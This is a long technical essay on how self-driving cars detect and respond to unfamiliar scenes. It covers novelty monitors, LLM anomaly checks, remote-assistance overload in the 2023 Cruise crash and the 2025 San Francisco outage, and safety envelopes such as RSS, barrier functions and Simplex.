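One sign that a scene is unfamiliar is disagreement between several copies of the driving policy. A developer trains the copies on the same logs, starting each from different random parameters. Training makes their plans similar in familiar scenes but doesn't constrain them in scenes far from the data, where the plans tend to differ. But copies trained on the same logs can also share a mistake. If all of them have learned to brake only for brake lights, they will all drive on towards a fallen drone, and a monitor that compares their plans will detect no disagreement.

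Another sign of unfamiliarity is distance from the training data. A neural network turns each scene into a list of numbers, called features, and the monitor measures how far these are from the stored features of familiar scenes. The monitor misses a strange object if the network gives that object ordinary features, for example by treating a fire hose like a shadow. It also raises false alarms for harmless differences, such as a street the car has never visited.

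Reconstruction error measures how badly an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on familiar scenes should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. However, a drone that fills 0.5% of the image can contribute at most 0.5% of the largest possible average error, and a good autoencoder may rebuild the drone well from familiar edges and textures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a version for ships in which a simulation predicts the ship's next state and an autoencoder checks whether that state would be unfamiliar.

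The newest method is to ask a language model whether a scene is odd. This draws on knowledge from outside driving, but the answers depend heavily on the model. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), three models gave one scene a 5% to 10% chance of being anomalous, while a small Llama model gave it 90%. For another scene, the Llama model gave 10%, and two of the others gave more than 80%.

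### Unusual scenes and bad decisions

A car can handle an unusual scene well and an ordinary one badly. A car that brakes for a fallen drone as it would for any other obstacle does not need an alarm. The public models that left the road at routine junctions did need an alarm, although nothing about those scenes was new.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, judge a scene together with what the car does in it. For example, a car should carry on past a stop sign on a billboard, and braking would be an error. If a fire hose full of water lies across the lane, the car should stop rather than drive over it as if it were debris. Both scenes are odd, so a monitor that measures only oddness gives the same alarm whether the car acts correctly or not.

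*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measured how well novelty predicts errors. It used AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5. For LaneSegNet, a model that draws a lane map from camera images, the novelty of the internal features scored up to 0.729. A monitor trained on examples of the model's errors scored 0.780 using similar features, and 0.825 using only the finished map.

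A monitor trained on the internal features of the driving model VAD scored 0.868 at predicting failures. A monitor given only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. A plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human's path, which is a poor guide to closed-loop driving. However, the internal features also brought no clear gain in predicting collisions or contact with the road edge.

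A monitor trained on errors learns only the kinds of error in its training examples. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work in which novelty scores were better at finding new scenarios and trained monitors were better at predicting errors. A developer preparing for unprecedented events would want both, since the trained monitor has no examples of such an event until one happens.

### Why most alarms are false

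Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 99% of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of familiar ones. A million scenes include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the monitor catches 99. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

So only about 9% of the alarms are real, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of scenes correctly. If it checks one scene per second, it raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

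For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.01%. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about 30,000 independent familiar scenes with no false alarms, which is easy for a large fleet. The 99% detection rate is much harder to establish because nobody has a sample of unprecedented events to test on. Researchers use stand-ins instead, such as objects they deliberately left out of the training data.

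The number of false alarms a developer can accept depends on how the car responds to them. Lifting off the accelerator for a few seconds does little harm even if 91% of alarms are false, but stopping in a freeway lane every 17 minutes would cause crashes.

### Filos and colleagues' worst plausible model

An early method used disagreement to choose a path as well as to raise an alarm. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of models, each of which estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a given path. Their planner looks for the path whose worst score is highest:

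maximise over paths y: min over models k of log qₖ(y | x)

Here x is the observed scene and qₖ is the likelihood that model k gives to the path. Suppose three models score one path 0.8, 0.7 and 0.01, and another path 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. A planner that relied on the first model alone would pick the first path. The pessimistic planner picks the second because its lowest score is 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the first.

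The researchers trained the models in one CARLA simulator town with no roundabouts, hills or unusually angled turns, then tested them on all three.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

Pessimism doubled the success rate at roundabouts, but 58% of attempts still failed. If no model in the ensemble has a good plan for a roundabout, choosing the least bad plan may not be enough. The gain depended on how the planner combined the models' scores. Averaging their log scores did about as well overall as pessimism, but judging each path by the highest score any model gave it led to success at only 6% of roundabouts, fewer than with the single model.

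Filos and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty four seconds before each of 50 crashes per method. Disagreement between models gave a useful warning, but a single model's estimate of how likely its plan was did not. This fits the earlier point that a model can remain confident in unfamiliar scenes.

In another version, the car asked an expert for a demonstration whenever its models' disagreement passed a threshold, and the models then trained on that demonstration. The car succeeded more often as it received more demonstrations. This method resembles DAgger, except that the car asks only when it is unsure. The researchers warn that learning on the road can make a model forget older skills.

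### A fast alarm and a slower judge

Language models contain more information about strange objects than an ensemble trained on one town, but they are slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that uses a large language model only when a scene is unfamiliar. A small language model converts a description of the scene into features, and a monitor compares them with those of earlier scenes. If the scene is too different from all the earlier ones, the large model reasons about whether it is dangerous and which of several prepared fallbacks to use.

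The planner keeps every fallback possible until the large model's answer arrives. It plans a separate path to each one but makes all the paths start with the same few seconds of movement, which allows enough time for the answer. A car that might have to pull over or stop would slow down during those seconds, because at full speed it could lose one of those options. Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle will reach the chosen fallback if the answer arrives within the assumed time and the planner predicts the vehicle's movement correctly.

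They tested the planner on a simulated delivery drone in 500 scenarios, allowing 1.5 seconds for an answer. The drone reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that kept fallback paths but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a path only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. These rates measure only whether the drone could carry out the decision, which may itself be wrong. In a separate text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 intervened in 89% of dangerous anomalies and in 10% of harmless ones.

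The alarm also worked in CARLA scenes based on real perception failures, such as a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights.

| Method | Input | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance in the car's own object detector | Image | 40% | 13% |
| Feature distance, small language model (MPNet) | List of objects | 69% | 5% |
| Feature distance, larger language model (Mistral) | List of objects | 95% | 5% |
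| GPT-4, asked directly | List of objects | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, asked to reason step by step | Image | 89% | 10% |
| Feature distance, image model (CLIP) | Image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, with no stored scenes from the anomalous routes | Image | 99% | 57% |

Comparing a scene with earlier ones worked better than asking GPT-4, partly because the earlier scenes gave the monitor a record of what was normal for this car. But the simulator gave Mistral a perfect list of objects, which no real car has. The last row shows how easily a monitor can mistake a new street for a dangerous one.

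Even Mistral's rates would be far from good enough on the road. If 1 scene in 10,000 were unfamiliar, about 1 alarm in 530 would be real. If GPT-4 then screened the alarms as accurately as it did in the air taxi test, about 1 in 60 of the remaining alarms would be real, but GPT-4 would have dismissed 11% of the real ones.

Delay is another obstacle. On a small onboard computer, detecting objects and computing their features took about 0.05 seconds. Getting a reasoned answer over the network took 3.1 seconds from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. A car moving at 25 metres per second travels 78 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 and over 470 metres while waiting for GPT-4.

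### What the monitors of 2025 and 2026 achieve

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut this delay in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* by compressing a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters until it could answer in about half a second, 50 times faster than before. The model would check the scene once or twice a second while the ordinary driving software controls the car. How well it detects anomalies depends heavily on the compression format, and with one common format it caught only 10.6% of them.

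Adejumo and colleagues, an overlapping team, focused on accuracy. Their monitor uses a vision-language model to identify the action a scene requires from a video that ends before the car's critical action, then compares the result with what the car did. On 235 artificial clips, it caught 77.3% of wrong actions and accepted 88.0% of right ones. When the same model assessed the car's action from the whole video, it caught 53.6% of wrong actions and accepted 92.8% of right ones.

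A variant of the method that uses hand-marked decision times caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard. The second type of error is usually more dangerous. The variant also took a median of 46.9 seconds per answer on a data-centre processor, so for now the method is better suited to searching logs for mistakes than to preventing them.

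Evidence that monitors improve driving is still limited. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates many candidate paths and applies a simple rule when they are uncertain, which raised the driving score on one CARLA benchmark by 1.7%. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) continues AESOP's approach by generating sets of possible fallbacks. All published detection rates are much too low for a car to stop at every alarm.

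### Slowing down, asking for help and stopping

Slowing down is the mildest response. It shortens the stopping distance and leaves time for a better decision, and slowing for a false alarm does little harm. Formal limits on speed and distance can apply the same caution all the time, even when there is no alarm.

When one of Waymo's cars is unsure how to proceed, it contacts a remote operations team for advice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote worker does not take control of the vehicle. Remote assistance suits a car that has already slowed or stopped, for example to find out whether it may drive round a barrier, but it can't help when a van cuts in 12 metres ahead.

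If the car cannot continue its trip safely, it seeks a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping in its lane or pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite its name, this condition does not have to carry the lowest available risk. The industry's standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A stop that is safe for one car may also be harmful when hundreds of cars stop at the same time.

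### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and Koopman combined the timelines from both reports.

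The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car predicts that she will be out of its lane in time and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
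| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. Braking at this moment would have avoided contact. |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering, at 31 km/h. |
| 0 | The car hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
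| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect. The car is already moving. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a fault mode that brings the car to a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. |

About two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the car's predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. The car eventually braked because something was occupying the road ahead. This general rule worked even though the car could no longer identify the object, but the braking came too late.

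The car moved again because its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to leave the traffic lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report: the car misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

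The software classified an event its engineers had not foreseen as a familiar kind of event, and the standard fallback for that kind caused further injuries. No alarm for unfamiliar situations kept the car stopped while somebody checked. The dragging ended because of a much simpler signal, when the woman's body resisted the car's motion, a wheel spun, and a monitor for mechanical trouble detected it. Without that monitor, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

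Staying still would have been much safer than pulling over, and Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff after any collision. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move at once because the company had faced heavy criticism when its stranded cars blocked traffic. Clearing the road quickly is sensible after a minor scrape but dangerous when someone is under the car.

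California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The regulator said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the crash.

### The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits until they answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

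Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and began to park its cars or call them back.

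At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside assistance. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers moved the remaining cars manually. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so most crossings succeeded.

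At least three Waymo cars also directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's filing shows that SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis must be the number of stops. City dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of public records that Fast Company examined.

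Each car did roughly what its designers intended. A dark traffic light is a rare but recorded event, and waiting for confirmation is a cautious response to it. The combination of a citywide outage and hundreds of cars relying on one remote team was new. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

### How a shared cause overwhelms the fallback

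Remote assistance is affordable because cars normally need help at different times, so a few workers can serve a large fleet. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars on the road, each car needs help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. The cars send 80 requests an hour, so one or two are open at a typical moment. Five remote workers are enough, since more than five requests overlap only about 0.3% of the time.

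Now suppose the power fails, and each moving car needs an answer every 50 minutes. At first the fleet sends 960 requests an hour, but the five workers can answer only 300. The backlog grows until 550 cars are standing still, with an average wait of 1 hour 50 minutes, and the 250 still driving send only as many requests as the workers can answer. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car. The example shows that a team with ample capacity on ordinary days can leave most of a fleet stranded when requests per car rise twelvefold.

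Stops also lead to more and longer stops, because a car waiting at a junction blocks the traffic behind it, including other robotaxis, and delays the people who come to move it. In a comment for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a system that treats each car as independent may have trouble determining which to move first. The outage also affected Waymo's own buildings, so the company began returning cars to its depot at about 3 pm, before the surge in requests.

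Power cuts are not the only events that can stop several cars at once. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that flooded streets stopped several more in November, and that the company paused its service there.

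Novelty monitors have the same weakness. The 0.1% false alarm rate in the earlier calculation is an average over ordinary days. If wildfire smoke turns the sky orange, every camera image in the city may differ greatly from the training data, and the monitors could raise false alarms in every car at once, which would cause the surge if the cars respond by stopping and asking for help.

More remote staff would help, but the example would need 16 workers instead of 5, and a worse event would need more. Giving many cars the same answer at once takes fewer staff. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that its cars can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Both measures prepare the fleet for another power cut. An alert that counted requests of every kind could also warn staff of a shared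 problem that nobody had foreseen, before they knew the cause.

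## Can a safety envelope protect against events nobody foresaw?

A safety envelope is a set of explicit limits on speed, distance or path. A separate program checks every planned action against these limits, so unlike a novelty monitor, it does not have to tell strange scenes from ordinary ones. If a delivery drone is lying in the lane, the program needs only the object's distance and speed, not its identity, to ensure that the car can still stop in time.

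An envelope could therefore protect a car even against some unprecedented events. Which ones depends on the assumptions behind the limits.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the best-known envelope for driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye as a definition of careful driving that engineers could prove a car follows. It has five rules:

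1. Do not hit the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule sets a minimum gap. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the front one suddenly brakes at the model's maximum rate.

- **Front car.** It brakes at b_max = 8 metres per second squared and travels v_front²/(2·b_max), or 56.25 metres, before it stops.
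- **Response.** The rear car takes ρ = 0.5 seconds to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at a = 2 metres per second squared during that time. It covers v_rear·ρ + ½·a·ρ², or 15.25 metres, and reaches 31 metres per second.
- **Braking.** It then brakes at b_min = 4 metres per second squared or harder, and needs at most (v_rear + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min), or 120.1 metres, to stop.

The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

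d = v_rear·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_rear + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_front²/(2·b_max)

With these numbers, d is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres. If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero. Changing one assumption can greatly change the result.

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared | 90 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 103 m |
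| The object ahead is already stationary | 135 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared | 199 m |

Suppose a car is following 79 metres behind a truck when the truck swerves and reveals a drone lying in the lane. The car needs 135 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it would hit the drone at about 21 metres per second. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops about 4 metres short of the drone. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists this kind of swerve among the events that break the rule's assumptions, along with a boulder that falls onto the road and abruptly stops the car in front.

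Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes, a case the original proof leaves out. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, it gives a required gap of zero, but the cars would collide while braking unless the gap was at least 1.9 metres. They add a term that corrects this.

### What the proof guarantees

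Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the first rule never hits the car ahead. The car starts with a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car must begin braking within the time ρ, at b_min or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Each such episode therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one.

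The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never rolls backwards, and that the rear car responds and brakes as specified. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds regardless of why the front car brakes, whether its driver saw a red light or a falling drone.

RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, but the car can still be in one. On a busy highway, for example, a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape another driver who steers into it. There would be no collisions only if all road users followed the rules.

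In the earlier cut-in, the van moved in 12 metres ahead of the car. RSS requires 72 metres at their speeds, so the van broke the second rule. Under the fifth rule, the car must then brake or swerve if doing so would prevent a crash without causing another. The human driver settled about 8 metres behind the van, but under RSS the car would have had to keep dropping back until the gap reached 40 metres.

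### Reachability, barrier functions and Simplex

Reachability analysis calculates everywhere other road users could go. If a van is travelling at 20 metres per second and can't accelerate or brake at more than 8 metres per second squared, it will be 16 to 24 metres further on after one second and 24 to 56 metres after two. The program rules out every place the van could occupy at each moment, then calculates where the car could be without entering those places. If the car has no possible position left at some moment, the manoeuvre is unsafe.

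*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) used this method to check driving decisions by a language model. In one test, a car was approaching a junction and the user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The check rejected this because the car would have had no collision-free position left after 2.4 seconds. It also rejected the second choice, but accepted the third, which was to slow down and stay in the lane. The system always keeps a fail-safe path ready in case the check rejects every choice.

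The area that other road users could reach grows so quickly that the program cannot allow for everything physically possible. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) notes that if the analysis assumed every nearby driver wanted a crash, it would predict one every few seconds in dense traffic. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), Althoff's group leaves out behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. The guarantee in *SanDRA* likewise covers only behaviour that follows the assumed traffic rules.

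A control barrier function, h, measures how far the car is from the edge of the safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the main result, that a system starting inside the region never leaves it if its controller always respects a limit on how fast h falls. A common form of the limit is

dh/dt ≥ −λ·h

Let h be the part of the gap that exceeds the RSS minimum, and let λ be 0.5 per second. When h is 10 metres, it may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. When h is 1 metre, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and when h is zero, it may not shrink at all. A filter changes the policy's command just enough to respect the limit, so the car slows gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment.

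The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, pairs a complex controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system gets close to an unsafe state. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply the idea to obstacle detection. A learned model drives the car, while a conventional program searches the lidar data for solid objects and brakes if the model has missed one. Engineers can prove that this program detects any object at distance x whose height is at least

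k·x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, the program would be certain to detect a drone 30 centimetres high from 20 metres away, without having a category for drones. Under the RSS assumptions above, a car can stop within 20 metres from just under 10 metres per second. It would have to stay below that speed to be sure of stopping for such an object.

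### Waymo's validation layer

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* gave more detail about the independent onboard system that checks every planned trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic laws. The system acts as a backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

This resembles Simplex, except that the checker is itself partly learned. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned checker can judge things that no distance formula covers, such as how a traffic law applies at a half-closed junction. But engineers cannot prove what it will do, as they can with a simple braking rule. If it learned from the same logs as the driving policy, both could fail in the same unfamiliar scene. Waymo's description of the layer omits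 how often it intervenes and how often those interventions are correct.

### Collisions avoided and progress lost

Guan and colleagues note that most public research on end-to-end driving improves benchmark results but doesn't provide formal guarantees. They expect practical systems to need checks that run while the car is driving. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such checks can prevent most collisions in simulation, even when the driving policy is poor.

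*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) added a filter to an undertrained driving policy. Without the filter, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four traffic scenarios. With it, the policy had no collisions in five 30-second runs of each scenario. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compared several filters on unsafe policies, including on a map that was new to them. Only the filters that kept a backup manoeuvre available prevented every collision. Those that checked a condition one step at a time allowed some collisions, probably because a car can be within a limit now but going too fast to stay within it a second later.

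A safety envelope can prevent collisions more easily if the car is allowed to abandon its manoeuvre. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) allowed a learned lane change only if the car was at least two seconds from a collision with the vehicles ahead and behind. Collisions fell almost to zero, but cars that would otherwise have collided abandoned the manoeuvre.

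Bansal and colleagues measured the same trade-off for their lidar check. They made the learned model miss an obstacle, either in the car's lane or close beside it, and ran each test 10 times.

| Missed obstacle | System | Runs with a collision | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | Learned model alone | 100% | 0% |
| In the lane | With lidar check | 0% | 0% |
| Beside the lane | Learned model alone | 0% | 100% |
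| Beside the lane | With lidar check | 0% | 10% |
| Beside the lane | With lidar check and lane positions | 0% | 70% |

The car completed no routes with an obstacle in the lane, partly because the test ended as soon as the car braked to a stop. In another simulator, the check passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could choose a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

The last row of the table uses lane positions from the learned model, which Simplex designs normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues prove that this is safe if only obstacle detection fails, since lane detection does not depend on it. If lane detection also fails, the car may ignore an obstacle that the original check would have made it stop for.

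*AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a similar idea on Fail2Drive, the benchmark that includes out-of-distribution scenarios. It adds parts one by one to SparseDriveV2, a camera-based policy. The results are averages over familiar and unfamiliar routes.

| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With a rule-based check | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better perception for the check | 0.050 | 74.0% |
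| With recovery planning as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with exact data from the simulator | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The rule-based check prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because it rejects bad plans without supplying good ones. Recovery planning adds a vision-language model that picks a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing the obstacle. The car may carry out only manoeuvres that pass the check. This got many more cars to their destinations, although moving again also caused some new collisions. Each decision takes seconds, so the method suits a car that has already stopped.

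Part of the improvement came from extra perception. The complete system used lidar, which SparseDriveV2 lacks, and the researchers trained additional detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles.

They also compared other envelopes on 160 of the routes. RSS braking reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, although the driving score rose slightly. A filter that could change only the car's speed reduced success to 48.8%. In one run, that filter braked in time, but the car then stood still until the test timed out.

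*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes reducing this drawback by making the filter stricter when the policy is less confident. In preliminary tests with small race cars, the filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter under the conditions it was built for, and the safety of the strictest one outside them. On public roads, this would work only if the policy's confidence fell in unfamiliar scenes, which ordinary training does not ensure.

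### Perception, friction and hard braking

An envelope can protect only against objects that the sensors detect. After the San Francisco collision in 2023, the Cruise car had lost track of the woman underneath it, so a distance rule would probably have let it pull over. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tested the effect of late information on a worst-case check at a simulated junction, delaying its observations of the other car in half-second steps. The longer the delay, the earlier the check had to intervene.

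Engineers have to assume what might come out of places hidden from the car's sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the examples of a pedestrian behind a vehicle and a car approaching round a bend. The speed engineers assume for the approaching car determines how slowly the self-driving car has to go.

Friction is even harder to allow for. Koopman and colleagues calculated the RSS gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second. It was about 41 metres when both cars could brake well, and 727 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car had excellent grip. The average condition of the road is not enough to set the gap, because one car's tyres may be on cleared tarmac while the other's are on ice half a metre to the side. In the earlier example with a gap of 79 metres, if the road under the rear car is slippery and it can brake at only 2 metres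 per second squared instead of 4, it hits the stopped front car at about 22 metres per second.

If engineers assumed the worst everywhere, the car would have to leave gaps of 700 metres even on a dry summer day, which nobody would accept. Other drivers will often move into even a 79-metre gap (2.6 seconds at 30 metres per second), forcing the car to drop back again.

Sudden braking also endangers the traffic behind. Suppose a human driver is following 30 metres behind a self-driving car, both travelling at 30 metres per second. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the envelope makes the car brake at 4 metres per second squared, the driver needs a gap of 9 metres to avoid a crash. If the car brakes at 8, the driver needs 45 metres and so crashes into it. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for that crash, but the passengers may still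 be hurt.

Traffic rules can conflict with each other. When Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules to their junction test, the car was going too fast to keep the required safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids unless there is a reason. No manoeuvre satisfied both rules, so the system switched to its fail-safe stop.

### Floodwater, closed lanes and police orders

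Some dangers do not involve a collision with another road user or object. A flooded road may contain no obstacle, so a car can keep a safe following distance and still drive into deep water. A lane may be clear beyond the cones that close it. A police officer's order to turn back does not change any of the distances that RSS uses.

Supporters of envelopes can reply that the limits need not concern distance alone. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain into many small parts, called micro-ODDs. Each has its own limits on factors such as friction, slope and the events to expect, so engineers can prove a safe gap for each one. The car switches between micro-ODDs as conditions change. Near a bridge in freezing weather, it drives as if there were ice. If a ball rolls into the street, it drives as if a child may follow. If conditions fit none of the normal micro-ODDs,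 it enters a defensive mode and usually stops. A developer could start by keeping its cars below 20 km/h in most conditions, then raise the limit for each condition as its engineers validate it.

Engineers could add the permitted area in the same way, by excluding any lane behind cones. They could also limit the car's speed so that it can always stop within the road it can see. The proof for each micro-ODD holds only if the car has selected the right one, and somebody still has to think of the conditions that define each micro-ODD.

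A limit based on friction might slow the car on a flooded road, but it would not keep the car out of deep water. That requires a limit on depth and a way to measure it, which an engineer will include only after thinking of floods.

Broader limits require less foresight. Koopman and colleagues mention a truck that spilled slime eels across a road. Hardly any engineer would write a rule about eels, but a car that slows down when its wheels begin to slip has some protection, though only once it is on the slime. A rule that the car must crawl over any surface it can't identify as ordinary road would take effect earlier, but the car might also crawl over puddles, shadows and fresh tarmac. The developer would then face the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms as with a novelty monitor.

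A police order is even harder to handle, because the right response may be to break a limit. At the roundabout where cones lead traffic round the wrong way, an envelope that enforces lane direction would keep the car stopped at the entrance until somebody changed the rule.

### IEEE 2846 and reasonable assumptions

The engineering association IEEE has tried to standardise what developers assume about other road users. Its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must take into account in each of a set of driving scenarios. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment from May 2026 adds more scenarios and types of road user. A companion document, IEEE 3321, explains how to select relevant scenarios, update the assumptions as a scene develops, and find suitable values for them.

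The IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, puts perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the overall system's safety in all scenarios.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulation to set values such as b_max, because these values determine both how safe and how usable the cars are. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora. Some of them vote on minimum assumptions that their own cars have to meet. Regulators occasionally attend as observers.

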